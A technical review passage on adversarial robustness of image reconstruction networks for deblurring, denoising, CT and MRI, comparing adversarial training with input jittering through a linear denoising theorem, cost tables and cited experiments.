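The first image test used a robust U-net to deblur MNIST digits, with $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=1$, and compared it with a U-net trained to minimise the mean squared error on measurements with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.15. The robust network had lower error at high noise levels. It kept this advantage, without retraining, on Poisson noise (the random variation in photon counts) and on blurs that neither network was trained on, including motion blur. On small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the two networks had similar errors at low noise, and the gap widened as the noise increased.

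van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues also reconstructed CT images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, with $\delta=0.002$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The comparison network trained on simulated scans with a photon count of 1,000. Both networks did about equally well at that dose, and the robust one did better as the count fell to 30. Its output changed more under small random disturbances, though. The researchers suspect that the comparison network only looked stable because it returned similar blurred images for every input.

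These comparisons somewhat favour the robust network, because the standard network was trained on a single noise level or dose and then tested on a wide range. A standard network trained on the whole range would have been a stronger baseline. The tests also used only random noise and changes in blur, and did not search for worst-case disturbances, so they do not measure accuracy under attack.

A test with two very different perturbation budgets showed a trade-off with clean accuracy. A simple network was more accurate at low noise when trained with $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, but it gave smoother images and was more accurate at high noise when trained with $\varepsilon=10^3$.

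In a smaller experiment, a linear reconstruction learned to differentiate signals made of five or ten sine waves. It kept about as many directions as there were waves and suppressed the rest, so a new feature outside those waves would mostly disappear. This is not special to the robust loss. Burger and colleagues give the gain that standard training on noisy data produces in each singular direction,

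$$g=\frac{\sigma\,\Pi}{\sigma^2\,\Pi+\Delta}$$

where $\Pi$ is the average energy of the training images in that direction and $\Delta$ is the energy of the noise. If the training images have no energy there, the gain is zero.

### When clean accuracy survives

In *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack*, Ning, Sun and colleagues (2023) reported that adversarial training did not reduce accuracy on unattacked images. They trained DnCNN on equal numbers of attacked and ordinary noisy images, with Gaussian noise of 25/255. The attack took five steps and could change each pixel by at most 0.012 of the brightness range. Before adversarial training, the attack lowered average PSNR on 12 test images from 29.8 to 29.0 dB. Afterwards, the network scored 29.6 dB without the attack and 29.7 dB with it.

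The 0.2 dB difference between the two clean averages could be a small loss or chance, because the undefended network scores 30.4 dB on the same test set in another of Ning and colleagues' tables. The score under attack is a bigger problem, because a good attack never improves the result. Ning and colleagues made the test disturbances by attacking DnCNN and a second version called DnCNN-B, but it is unclear whether they attacked the defended network itself. If they did not, the test shows only that disturbances made for other networks no longer work.

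The perturbation limit was also small, at 0.012 per pixel (about 3/255), while Yan and colleagues allowed a root-mean-square change of 5/255. The undefended DnCNN, trained for one known noise level, also dropped by only 0.8 dB under attack, whereas DnCNN-B, which has to handle unknown noise levels, dropped by 4.0 dB. The network that Yan and colleagues defended was, like DnCNN-B, built for unknown noise levels.

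The small budget and the weak test are more likely than the ease of denoising to explain why clean accuracy didn't fall. Denoising is easier than most inverse problems because all singular values are 1, so inversion amplifies nothing. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Yan and colleagues found a loss of clean accuracy in denoising with a closely related network.

These denoising results are several years old. For MRI, *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (Wattad, Shor and Bronstein, 2025) measures more recently how much adversarial training reduces reconstruction quality on clean data. Its attack changes where the scanner samples k-space instead of the values it records. With parallel lines, for example, the attack swaps four of the 80 recorded lines for four skipped ones in a single step. The training was meant to help networks transfer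 to other scanners, so the paper reports the loss on clean data but not the gain in robustness to attack.

Training with adversarial changes to the sampling lowered the clean accuracy of a U-net with a fixed pattern of parallel lines from 31.55 to 31.23 dB on brain scans at fourfold acceleration. A transformer, which relates distant parts of the image directly, stayed at 31.9 dB. The drop was larger, between 0.4 and 1.0 dB, when the networks also learned where to sample. Random changes to the sampling reduced clean accuracy more than adversarial ones in seven of eight comparisons, but the random changes were also much larger in some cases. Wattad and colleagues disturbed only about half of the training examples and reduced the disturbance to zero by the last epoch, which probably helped keep the drops in accuracy small.

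## Input jittering and its equivalence to adversarial training in linear denoising

Adversarial training computes a new attack for every batch. Input jittering adds random noise instead, which takes almost no computation. Random noise does far less damage than an attack of the same size, so it is not obvious that jittering should work.

Evidence from image classifiers was mixed. Krainovic and colleagues cite several papers in which training with noise made classifiers noticeably more robust, but also a re-evaluation by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that found the gains were small compared with those from adversarial training. These results don't carry over directly to reconstruction, because a classifier's robustness depends on its distance from a decision boundary, which a reconstruction network doesn't have. For a simplified denoising problem, however, Krainovic and colleagues proved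 that jittering of the right strength leads to the same reconstruction as adversarial training.

### The loss and what it penalises

Input jittering minimises

$$L_{\sigma_w}(H)=\mathbb{E}\,\|H(y+w)-x\|^2,\qquad w\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_w^2 I)$$

The software draws a new $w$ every time it uses a training pair. The standard deviation of the noise in each measurement is $\sigma_w$. No noise is added at test time. Apart from the random draw, a training step is the same as in standard training.

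Jittering may lengthen training. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, pointed out that a network has to see each example many more times to average out the noise. In the denoising experiments of Krainovic and colleagues, however, standard training, jittering and adversarial training all converged after roughly 600 passes through the data.

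For small noise, the network is nearly linear around $y$, so $H(y+w)\approx H(y)+Jw$, where $J$ is the Jacobian. Squaring the error gives three terms:

$$\|H(y)-x\|^2+2\,(H(y)-x)^\top Jw+\|Jw\|^2$$

The middle term averages to zero because $w$ is as likely to point one way as the other. The last term averages to $\sigma_w^2$ times the sum of the squares of all entries of $J$, written $\|J\|_F^2$. This leaves

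$$L_{\sigma_w}(H)\approx\mathbb{E}\left[\|H(y)-x\|^2+\sigma_w^2\,\|J\|_F^2\right]$$

Jittering therefore acts like a Jacobian penalty, which is how random noise can protect against attacks. A small attack does the most harm along the direction to which the output is most sensitive. The penalty adds up the squared sensitivities in all directions, so it limits the largest one, but it also suppresses sensitivities that an attacker would never use.

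The approximation leaves out a term of the same order in the noise. If the expansion includes the curvature of $H$, the loss also contains

$$\sigma_w^2\sum_k\,(H_k(y)-x_k)\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 H_k}{\partial y_i^2}$$

where $k$ runs over output pixels and $i$ over measurements. This term can be negative without limit, so it would be dangerous to minimise directly. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed why it is safe to drop. Many images $x$ can produce the same measurements $y$, and the squared error is lowest when the network returns their average. Jittering shifts this best output only by an amount of order $\sigma_w^2$. The errors $H_k(y)-x_k$ then nearly cancel when averaged over the possible images, even if each of them is large, and the whole term shrinks to order $\sigma_w^4$.

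The remaining term penalizes squared first derivatives and belongs to the family of Tikhonov penalties. The argument requires small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to come close to the best possible function. Bishop credits an earlier paper by Andrew Webb with the version that includes second derivatives.

Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, described Gaussian input noise as a penalty on curvature rather than on the Jacobian. They worked with image classifiers and expanded the loss instead of the network's output. The two descriptions agree for squared error, because the curvature of the loss with respect to the input consists of the Jacobian term and the second-derivative term above.

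If the reconstruction is linear, $J$ is the reconstruction matrix and the second derivatives are zero, so the expansion is exact at any noise level. In the two-pattern example, with stripes of unit strength and no other noise, jittering gives the stripes a gain of $0.01/(0.01^2+\sigma_w^2)$. This is the bounded factor from classical regularisation, with $\sigma_w^2$ as the regularisation strength.

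Jittering adds noise to the input during training, which changes the matrix $H$ that training produces. It is easy to confuse with *randomised smoothing*, a defence for classifiers that adds noise at test time and combines the outputs for many noisy copies of the input. Smoothing would not change a linear reconstruction, because averaging over the noisy copies returns $Hy$ again.

### Denoising a signal in a subspace

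The proof concerns denoising, where $y=x+z$. Krainovic and colleagues assume that the signal is a random mixture of $d$ fixed patterns, $x=Uc$. The patterns are the columns of $U$, which are orthogonal and have unit length, and $c$ contains $d$ independent Gaussian coefficients. The average energy of the signal, $\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2$, is $\sigma_c^2$.

The noise has total energy $\sigma_z^2$, spread evenly over all $n$ dimensions. Only the fraction $d/n$ falls in the subspace that the patterns span, which amounts to

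$$s=\sigma_z^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

Suppose $\sigma_z^2=\sigma_c^2=1$ and the signal uses a tenth of the dimensions. The measurements then contain as much noise as signal, but $s$ is only 0.1. Multiplying the measurements by $UU^\top$ projects them onto the subspace, which removes 90% of the noise energy and leaves the signal intact.

The remaining noise overlaps with the signal, so the only thing left to do is to shrink the projected image by some factor $\alpha$. This loses part of the signal and lets through part of the noise. The clean error is

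$$C(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_c^2+\alpha^2 s$$

and it is lowest at $\alpha=\sigma_c^2/(\sigma_c^2+s)$, which is also what standard training produces.

An attacker can add a disturbance $e$ of length $\varepsilon$, which changes the output by $\alpha e$ if $e$ lies in the subspace. The most damaging choice points in the direction of the error that is already there, so the lengths add up. In high dimensions the original error has nearly the same length for every image, and the worst-case error becomes

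$$W(\alpha)=\left(\alpha\varepsilon+\sqrt{C(\alpha)}\right)^2$$

Stronger shrinkage weakens the attack but raises $C(\alpha)$ once $\alpha$ is below the clean optimum. The best compromise, for $\varepsilon<\sigma_c$, is

$$\alpha=\frac{\sigma_c^2-\dfrac{\varepsilon\,\sigma_c\sqrt{s}}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+s-\varepsilon^2}}}{\sigma_c^2+s}$$

For $\varepsilon\ge\sigma_c$ the best factor is 0, because the attacker has enough energy to cancel the signal and the safest output is a blank image. Krainovic and colleagues adversarially trained U-nets to denoise images and saw the same switch at close to the predicted budget.

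### Why no other matrix does better

Finding the best $\alpha$ is ordinary calculus. The difficulty lies in proving that no other matrix $H$ has a lower worst-case error than a shrunken projection. The proof has four steps:

1. **Ignore the noise outside the subspace.** A matrix could in principle mix this noise into the output. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so flipping its sign outside the subspace doesn't change the average error. Because the squared error is convex, averaging the two cases shows that ignoring this noise is at least as good as using it.
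2. **Simplify the attacker's search.** If $v$ is the error before the attack, then
$$\max_{\|e\|\le\varepsilon}\|v+He\|^2=\min_{\lambda}\left[\lambda\varepsilon^2+v^\top\left(I-\tfrac{1}{\lambda}HH^\top\right)^{-1}v\right]$$
where $\lambda$ must be at least the largest squared singular value of $H$. A search over a whole vector $e$ becomes a search over a single number.
3. **Use the same gain in every direction.** The matrix may amplify some patterns more than others. However, signal and noise are equally strong in all directions of the subspace, and Jensen's inequality shows that replacing the gains by their average never makes the worst-case error larger.
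4. **Solve for the gain.** With a single gain $\alpha$, the minimum over $\lambda$ is $W(\alpha)$, and setting its derivative to zero gives the formula above. The matrix $\alpha UU^\top$ reaches this lower bound, so it is optimal.

### The matching jitter level

Jitter adds noise energy $\sigma_w^2 d$ inside the subspace. Training with it is therefore the same as standard training on noisier data, with $s+\sigma_w^2 d$ in place of $s$, and gives

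$$\alpha=\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+s+\sigma_w^2 d}$$

Setting this equal to the best robust factor and solving for the jitter yields

$$\sigma_w^2 d=\frac{\varepsilon^2 s+\varepsilon\,\sigma_c\sqrt{s}\,\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+s-\varepsilon^2}}{\sigma_c^2-\varepsilon^2}$$

With this much jitter, a linear denoiser reaches the lowest possible worst-case error, although it is never trained on attacks. Krainovic and colleagues checked this numerically by training a one-layer linear network with jittering and with adversarial training at a range of attack budgets, and the worst-case errors were the same.

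Jittering matches adversarial training here because every direction of the subspace has the same signal strength and the same noise strength, so only one number, $\alpha$, is left to choose. Any method that lowers $\alpha$ by an adjustable amount can reach the right value. A penalty on the squared entries of $H$ would work equally well, since for a linear denoiser it is identical to jittering. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence that random noise imitates an attack than it may seem, and the match is no longer exact in general when the forward operator affects directions unequally.

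The jitter also has to be much larger than the attack, because random noise spreads over all $n$ dimensions.

### What robustness costs in this model

The clean error of the best robust denoiser is

$$C=\frac{\sigma_c^2\,s}{\sigma_c^2+s-\varepsilon^2}$$

This rises with $\varepsilon$, so more protection always lowers clean accuracy if there is any noise. The table uses $\sigma_c^2=1$ and $s=0.1$. "Standard" is the denoiser that minimises the clean error, with $\alpha=0.909$, and "robust" is the best denoiser for the given budget.

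| $\varepsilon^2$ | Robust $\alpha$ | Robust clean error | Standard worst-case error | Robust worst-case error | Jitter energy $\sigma_w^2 d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.882 | 0.092 | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0.034 |
| 0.1 | 0.818 | 0.100 | 0.347 | 0.331 | 0.122 |
| 0.3 | 0.733 | 0.125 | 0.639 | 0.570 | 0.264 |
| 0.9 | 0.299 | 0.500 | 1.355 | 0.982 | 2.242 |

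Take the row for $\varepsilon^2=0.1$, where the attack has a tenth of the energy of the signal. The square root in the formula for $\alpha$ is then exactly 1, so

$$\alpha=\frac{1-\sqrt{0.1}\cdot\sqrt{0.1}}{1.1}=\frac{0.9}{1.1}=0.818$$

The clean error rises by 10%, from 0.091 to 0.100, which lowers PSNR by about 0.4 dB. The worst-case error falls by about 5%, or 0.2 dB, from $(0.287+0.302)^2=0.347$ to $(0.259+0.316)^2=0.331$.

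The best possible linear defence lowers the worst-case error by 0.016 and raises the clean error by 0.009. But the attack raised the standard denoiser's error by 0.256, so the defence removes only 6% of that increase. Most of the increase is unavoidable in this model, which fits the earlier observation that defences have little to gain in denoising.

The required jitter has an energy of 0.122 inside the signal subspace, slightly more than the attack's energy. If that subspace has a tenth of the dimensions of the full space, the jitter's total energy is 1.22, about twelve times the attack's and more than the signal's.

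The trade-off worsens as the budget grows. At $\varepsilon^2=0.3$, the robust denoiser's worst-case error is 11% lower than the standard denoiser's, but its clean error is 37.5% higher. At $\varepsilon^2=0.9$, the standard denoiser does worse under attack than a blank image, which always has an error of 1. The robust denoiser's error under attack is only just below 1, and its clean error is 5.5 times the standard denoiser's.

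### No trade-off without noise

If $s=0$, the formula gives $\alpha=1$ for every budget below $\sigma_c$. The denoiser only projects onto the subspace, its clean error is 0, and its worst-case error is $\varepsilon^2$. Standard training already finds this solution, so there is no trade-off between clean and worst-case error.

The worst-case error is then $(\alpha\varepsilon+(1-\alpha)\sigma_c)^2$. As with the stripes in the two-pattern example, the expression in brackets is linear in $\alpha$, so it is smallest at either $\alpha=1$ or $\alpha=0$.

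Jittering does not have this property. Applying the example's jitter energy of 0.122 to noise-free signals would reduce $\alpha$ to 0.891. The denoiser would become both less accurate and less robust, with the clean error rising from 0 to 0.012 and the worst-case error at $\varepsilon^2=0.1$ rising from 0.100 to 0.153. The matching formula avoids this because it sets the jitter to zero when $s=0$.

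Linear regression shows the same contrast between noise and attacks. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, studied a model that predicts one number from several inputs with weights $\beta$, while an attacker can change the inputs by up to $\delta$. If the prediction is off by $r$ before the attack, the worst squared error in the Euclidean case is

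$$(|r|+\delta\|\beta\|)^2=r^2+2\delta|r|\,\|\beta\|+\delta^2\|\beta\|^2$$

Random input noise with variance $\sigma^2$ instead gives $r^2+\sigma^2\|\beta\|^2$, the loss of ridge regression. This lacks the adversarial loss's middle term, which penalizes large weights when the model fits badly and disappears when it fits perfectly.

Ribeiro and colleagues proved that if there are more weights than data points, and no data point is redundant, the smallest weights that fit the data exactly remain optimal under adversarial training until $\delta$ reaches a threshold. At a large enough $\delta$, all the weights become zero. Ridge regression stops fitting the data exactly as soon as the penalty is positive, and it shrinks the weights but never to zero. In denoising, measurement noise keeps the error above zero, so the robust solution changes gradually with $\delta$ and jittering can match it.

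When the noise is very small, robustness adds very little clean error in absolute terms, but the relative increase is not small. As $s$ approaches 0, the ratio of robust to standard clean error approaches $\sigma_c^2/(\sigma_c^2-\varepsilon^2)$. At $\varepsilon^2=0.1$ and $\sigma_c^2=1$, this is an 11% increase, so PSNR would still drop by almost 0.5 dB.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem compares only linear denoisers, which multiply the measurements by a fixed matrix. The first version of the proof also required this matrix to be symmetric, but the published version dropped that condition. A non-linear denoiser can do much better when the signals are not Gaussian. For example, if the signal is always 1 or −1 and there is no noise, the best linear denoiser has a worst-case error of 0.25 at $\varepsilon=0.5$, but a denoiser that returns the sign of the measurement makes no error.

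Real images don't lie in a single known subspace with equal energy in every direction. Edges and textures vary from image to image, and networks adapt their output to them. The proof also limits the attack's Euclidean norm, and a maximum-norm limit would lead to a different worst disturbance.

The assumption of a large dimension is the least worrying. The exact result holds as $d$ goes to infinity, but it depends on the error having nearly the same length for every signal, which is already a good approximation for modest $d$. In the example with $\varepsilon^2=0.1$, the formula overstates the worst-case error of the robust denoiser by only about 0.1% at $d=100$.

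The jitter formula is also inconvenient because it depends on $d$, the dimension of the subspace that best describes the data, which is unknown for a set of photographs. Krainovic and colleagues chose the jitter for their networks by training at many noise levels and measuring each network's worst-case error on validation images. This search multiplies the number of training runs and still needs attacks, although only for evaluation.

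### Penalising the Jacobian or the weights of a U-net

For a linear denoiser, jittering, a Jacobian penalty and a penalty on the squared weights are the same thing. Krainovic and colleagues tested whether this still holds for a U-net that removes Gaussian noise from greyscale photographs. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 per pixel. They compared the following losses with adversarial and standard training:

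- Input jittering.
- The squared error plus $\lambda\|J\|_F^2$, the Jacobian penalty.
- The squared error plus $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$, where $\theta$ contains the network's weights. This is known as *weight decay*.

Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per output pixel, or 16,384 passes for a 128 × 128 image. The researchers instead drew a random Gaussian vector $u$ with unit variance and used $\|J^\top u\|^2$, which takes a single backward pass and equals $\|J\|_F^2$ on average.

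Jittering and the Jacobian penalty both made the U-net about as robust as adversarial training did, though the Jacobian penalty had a slightly higher clean error. Weight decay was less accurate than both on clean inputs and under attack, and the value of $\lambda$ that theory recommends for linear denoisers did not produce a robust network. This makes sense because a deep network's Jacobian, which measures how strongly the output reacts to the input, depends on how the layers combine, so shrinking all the weights is an imprecise way to reduce sensitivity.

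When the settings were tuned for a large attack, at 30% of the signal's energy, the network trained with jittering produced visibly smoother photographs than the networks trained adversarially or with the Jacobian penalty, which kept more texture.

The difference probably arises because the first-order expansion does not hold for strong jitter. The Jacobian penalty measures only how the network responds to tiny changes, whereas jittering trains it on inputs some distance away. For example, the sign rule has zero slope at a measurement of 1, so its Jacobian penalty there is zero. But jitter with a standard deviation of 1 flips the sign about 16% of the time, and each flip causes a squared error of 4, so the average jittering loss is about 0.63.

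For the same reason, a small Jacobian does not guarantee robustness to larger attacks. It may also make a network look more robust than it is, because gradient attacks rely on the same slopes that the penalty flattens.

The Jacobian penalty needed about 1.4 times as much memory as jittering and took about four times as long per pass through the data. Adversarial training with three attack steps takes roughly as long, so the penalty saves little computing time. Its main advantage over jittering in this test was that it smoothed the images less.

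## Input jittering beyond denoising

In the denoising theorem, the best linear reconstruction depends on a single shrinkage factor, which jittering can set to any value. A blur or an incomplete scan weakens some directions of the image more than others, so each direction needs its own gain. Jittering still has only one adjustable parameter, its strength. Krainovic and colleagues found that jittering also improves robustness in these problems but can fall short of adversarial training.

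### The gain in each direction

Keep the signal model from the theorem, a random mixture of $d$ patterns with average energy $\sigma_c^2$, but suppose that the instrument multiplies a pattern by $\lambda$. This $\lambda$ is a singular value of $A$ restricted to the signal subspace. If the reconstruction applies a gain $g$ to that direction, jittering chooses the $g$ that minimises

$$(1-g\lambda)^2\sigma_c^2+g^2N,\qquad N=\sigma_z^2\frac{d}{m}+\sigma_w^2 d$$

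where $N$ is the measurement noise plus the jitter energy in the $d$ signal directions, and $m$ is the number of measurements. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$g=\frac{\sigma_c^2\lambda}{\sigma_c^2\lambda^2+N}$$

The reconstruction then returns a share $g\lambda$ of the true signal in that direction. The table uses $\sigma_c^2=1$, measurement noise of 0.01 and jitter energy of 0.10, for a strong direction with $\lambda=1$ and a weak one with $\lambda=0.1$:

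| Training | $N$ | Gain, strong | Gain, weak | Share recovered, strong | Share recovered, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jitter | 0.01 | 0.99 | 5.0 | 99% | 50% |
| Jitter | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 90% | 8% |

Without jitter, the reconstruction multiplies any disturbance along the weak direction by 5. Jitter reduces this factor to 0.83 but also removes most of the real signal in that direction.

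This explains why jittering produces smoother images. The recovered share drops to one half at $\lambda=\sqrt N/\sigma_c$, so the jitter in the table moves the halfway point from $\lambda=0.1$ to $\lambda=0.33$. A blur weakens fine detail most. With a Gaussian blur of two pixels and equal signal energy at all frequencies, the reconstruction returns stripes at half strength when they repeat every 5.9 pixels without jitter and every 8.5 pixels with it.

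Jittering can smooth photographs even in denoising, where every $\lambda$ is 1, because fine texture has much less energy than broad shapes. A small $\sigma_c^2$ in a given direction lowers the share recovered there, just as a small $\lambda$ does.

Auras and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off between accuracy and robustness by reconstructing signals of 1,024 values from 512 random measurements. They used a linear method that penalises differences between neighbouring values. With a very weak penalty, the squared error was 4.4 on ordinary noisy data and 86.4 under attack. A much stronger penalty raised the error on noisy data to 30.9 and lowered the error under attack to 51.5. They also expect attacks on networks to exploit directions with small singular values, but leave this as an open question.

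### Why equal noise in all directions is not optimal

An attack does the most damage where the reconstruction has a large gain. In the example, a good defence should therefore reduce the gain of 5.0 in the weak direction and leave the gain of 0.99 in the strong direction unchanged. Jitter adds the same noise energy to both directions, so it also lowers the gain in the strong direction, which reduces accuracy and gives little protection.

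Krainovic and colleagues have a formula for the best linear reconstruction under attack, but only as a conjecture. Writing $N_0$ for the measurement noise alone, the gain in each direction is

$$g=b-\sqrt{b^2-\mu},\qquad b=\frac{1+\mu\left(\lambda^2+N_0/\sigma_c^2\right)}{2\lambda}$$

The number $\mu$ is the same for all directions, and a one-dimensional search finds it for a given attack budget. No gain can exceed $\sqrt\mu$. A larger budget makes $\mu$ smaller, which lowers the large gains first and barely changes gains far below $\sqrt\mu$. As the budget goes to zero, $\mu$ grows without bound and $g$ approaches its value from standard training.

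The missing step in the proof is swapping the order of two operations. Calculating the exact worst-case error requires finding the best value of an auxiliary number for each image and then averaging over images. In the conjecture, the averaging comes first, and a single best value is then found for all images. The order should not matter in high dimensions, where the relevant quantity is nearly the same for every image.

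The formula shows how much is at stake in the example. Suppose that half of the directions in a large problem are strong and half are weak, with a total signal energy of 1. The attack has energy $\varepsilon^2=0.00417$, which is less than 1% of the energy in the noise-free measurements. At this budget, the conjectured optimum has the same weak gain as jittering with $N=0.11$:

| Reconstruction | Gain, strong | Gain, weak | Clean error | Worst-case error |
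|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, $N=0.01$ | 0.99 | 5.0 | 0.255 | 0.682 |
| Jittering, $N=0.08$ | 0.93 | 1.11 | 0.408 | 0.505 |
| Jittering, $N=0.11$ | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.433 | 0.506 |
| Conjectured optimum | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.429 | 0.502 |

Jittering with $N=0.11$ nearly doubles the clean error in the strong directions, from 0.010 to 0.018. Weaker jitter, with $N=0.08$, is a better compromise because it achieves about 98% of the possible reduction in worst-case error and has a lower clean error than the conjectured optimum.

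Robustness raises the clean error much more here than in denoising. With $N=0.08$, protecting against an attack with less than 1% of the measured energy raises the clean error by 60%, or about 2 dB. In the earlier denoising example, protecting against an attack with 10% of the signal energy raised it by only 10%.

Simulations by Krainovic and colleagues are consistent with this. They adversarially trained linear reconstructions of signals with 50 patterns in 100 dimensions, using one forward operator whose singular values fall linearly and one whose singular values fall geometrically, as $0.7^i$. The worst-case errors essentially matched the conjecture's predictions. Jittering at its best level was slightly less robust than adversarial training for both operators. In further simulations with other operators and noise levels, the gap was also small relative to the error of the standard reconstruction.

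Jitter with different strengths in different directions could close the gap in the linear model. In the example, jitter with about 80 times as much energy in the weak direction as in the strong one would reproduce the conjectured optimum. The framework of van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues can include Gaussian noise of this kind.

### Tests on photographs and knee scans

Krainovic and colleagues compared standard training, jittering and adversarial training on three tasks, with U-nets throughout:

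- **Denoising** colour photographs from the ImageNet collection, cropped to 128 × 128 pixels for training.
- **Deconvolution** of similar photographs after a Gaussian blur.
- **MRI reconstruction** from single-coil fastMRI knee scans at fourfold acceleration, with about 31,000 image slices for training.

The attacks had up to 30% of the signal's energy for photographs and up to 3% for MRI, where they changed the k-space data. Each attack step had a length of $2.5\,\varepsilon$ divided by the number of steps, so the search could reach the limit and then move along it.

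The researchers trained U-nets at many jitter levels and chose the best level for each budget. In denoising, the best levels closely followed the theorem's formula, with $d$ set to 32,000 out of 49,152 dimensions. Because $d$ is effectively a free parameter for photographs, the agreement mainly supports the shape of the predicted curve.

Jittering was as robust as adversarial training in denoising. It also had lower clean error, and this advantage grew with the attack budget. In deconvolution and MRI, jittering made the networks clearly more robust than standard training did, but adversarial training achieved a lower worst-case error. The linear theory predicts this pattern, although a U-net is not linear and the theory may not fully explain it.

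At larger budgets, jittering again produced smoother images than adversarial training, most noticeably in deconvolution. Jittering may still lose texture in denoising despite its low clean error, because faint texture contributes little to the squared error.

### Computing time

Krainovic and colleagues measured the cost of each method for colour denoising on one Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics processor:

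| Training | GPU time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.0 hours | 9,523 MiB |
| Jittering | 3.0 hours | 9,523 MiB |
| Adversarial, three attack steps | 9.7 hours | 9,971 MiB |

Each attack step added about 2.2 hours, so training with ten steps would take around 25 hours.

These figures exclude the search for the jitter level. Four jittering runs take 12 hours, longer than one adversarial run with three attack steps. But the same jittered networks can be reused for every attack budget, whereas adversarial training needs a new network for each. Jittering is therefore much faster if its level is already known or if an engineer wants to compare many budgets, but it may save no time for a single network at one budget.

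### Networks trained without noise

Genzel and colleagues had already reported in 2020 that jittering protects against attacks. During training, they varied the noise strength at random between zero and a maximum. This prepares a network for a range of noise levels, whereas Krainovic and colleagues tuned one level for each attack budget.

To test whether jittering mattered, Genzel and colleagues trained two versions of an unrolled network, one with jittering and one on noise-free measurements. Both reconstructed handwritten digits of 784 pixels from 300 random measurements. Without jittering, the error grew sharply once the attack reached about 15% of the measurement norm. The published curves come from a single digit, and 15% is six times the limit they used for knee scans, so this test does not show how much jittering helps against small attacks.

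A second test used a much smaller adversarial disturbance, of 1%, on two U-nets that reconstructed CT images of simulated ellipses from 60 viewing angles. The U-net trained without noise turned barely visible distortions in its input into clear artefacts, while the one trained with jittering gave a much better image.

Genzel and colleagues compare noise-free training to an *inverse crime*, a term for testing a reconstruction method on simulated data that fit its assumptions too perfectly. Real scans can cause the same problem. Researchers often start with complete, noisy measurements $\tilde y$ and compute the training image as $x=A_{\text{full}}^{-1}\tilde y$. They then create the accelerated scan by keeping only some of the measurements, $y=P\tilde y$. With the forward operator $A=PA_{\text{full}}$, this gives

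$$Ax=PA_{\text{full}}A_{\text{full}}^{-1}\tilde y=P\tilde y=y$$

The training pair fits the forward model exactly, with $z=0$. The scanner noise remains in both the data and the target image, so the network learns to reproduce it.

This qualifies a conclusion of Krainovic and colleagues, who write that training on real data makes networks somewhat more robust because the data often contain slight noise. The benefit should appear only if the target image does not contain the same noise. In their knee experiments, they also created accelerated scans from complete ones, which may be one reason standard training produced fragile networks there.

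Genzel and colleagues concluded that adding Gaussian noise during training seems to be enough to make networks resist attacks, but they did not compare it with adversarial training. Buğday and colleagues say that their false-line attack results contradict the finding that networks are resilient.

The training noise also has to be strong enough. In their test with 512 measurements, Auras and colleagues trained networks with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.03, then let an attack change each measurement by up to 0.2. The squared error rose from 0.4 to 25.5 for a U-net and from 0.3 to 23.6 for an iterative network. Total variation, the classical baseline, did better under attack, with an error of 11.5. These results are consistent with the denoising theory, in which the jitter needs far more total energy than the attack.

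### Deblurring networks that remained fragile

Gandikota, Chandramouli and Moeller (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Image Deblurring*, found that training with noise does not guarantee robustness. They attacked four published deblurring networks, using the weights that the developers had released. The attack could change every pixel by up to 4/255 of the brightness range and ran for 250 steps. Average PSNR on blurred photographs of faces was:

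| Network | Given the blur? | Noise in training? | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPRNet | No | No | 26.8 dB | 11.3 dB |
| DeblurGANv2 | No | No | 27.1 dB | 5.7 dB |
| Deep Wiener network | Yes | Yes | 22.9 dB | 11.7 dB |
| Learned gradient descent | Yes | Yes | 27.0 dB | 24.1 dB |

The deep Wiener network lost 11 dB even though it was trained with noise, while learned gradient descent lost only 3 dB. On general photographs, they lost 7 dB and 2 dB, respectively.

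The result is weaker evidence against jittering than it seems. The experiment did not include a deep Wiener network trained without noise, so the noise may have given some protection, though not enough. The network's developers had not chosen its noise level to resist attacks, whereas Krainovic and colleagues tuned the noise level for each attack budget. The comparison also favours learned gradient descent, because Gandikota and colleagues designed the attack against a 10-step version but scored a 50-step version. An attack designed for all 50 steps might have done more damage.

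The difference in budget type probably does not explain the disagreement. If a photograph has a typical brightness of half the maximum, changing every pixel by 4/255 adds a perturbation with about 0.1% of the image's energy. Krainovic and colleagues show that a perturbation with the same relative energy visibly damages the output of a standard deconvolution network. However, they did not test jittering under a per-pixel limit.

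Gandikota and colleagues kept the attack budget fixed and reduced the width of the blur from 25 to 17 and then 11 pixels. The deep Wiener network became harder to attack as the blur shrank. This also fits the account based on weak directions, in which the attack exploits details that the blur nearly removes.

### Ordinary noise in CT

Most disturbances in a hospital are random, not designed to do harm. In *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction*, Maier, Kachelrieß and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary photon noise but no attacks. An AI agent implemented and tuned 26 reconstruction methods, which the researchers compared on simulated breast scans with 128 viewing angles.

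The researchers first trained the methods that needed training on noise-free data. They then added noise to the test measurements, about 1 to 2% at the thickest part of the object, and finally retrained the networks on data with the same kind and level of noise. They scored each method as 1 minus the ratio of its root-mean-square error to that of filtered back-projection, the basic classical CT method, so 0 means no improvement over that baseline and 1 means a perfect image.

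| Method | Trained and tested without noise | Trained without noise, tested with it | Trained and tested with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-domain denoiser | 0.895 | 0.000 | 0.958 |
| ITNet, an unrolled network | 0.893 | 0.578 | 0.938 |
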